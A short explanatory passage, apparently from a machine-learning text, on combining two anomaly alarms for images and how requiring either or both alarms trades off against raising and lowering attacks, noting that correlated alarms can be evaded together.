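Flagging an input when either alarm goes off protects against the raising attack, because an anomaly has to evade both alarms. But even on a normal day, this rule produces more alarms than the staff can review. Requiring both alarms nearly removes the effect of the lowering attack and meets both limits, with 19 misses. Under the raising attack, it misses 91 anomalies because each has to evade only one alarm.

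The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the two alarms are independent. Alarms that use the same encoder are likely to miss the same inputs, and an attacker who knows about both can search for a change that gets past both, as the boundary attack on CIFAR-10 did with the classifier and its alarm. A second signal helps most when it depends on something the attacker can't alter along with the image, such as a record of which scanner produced it.
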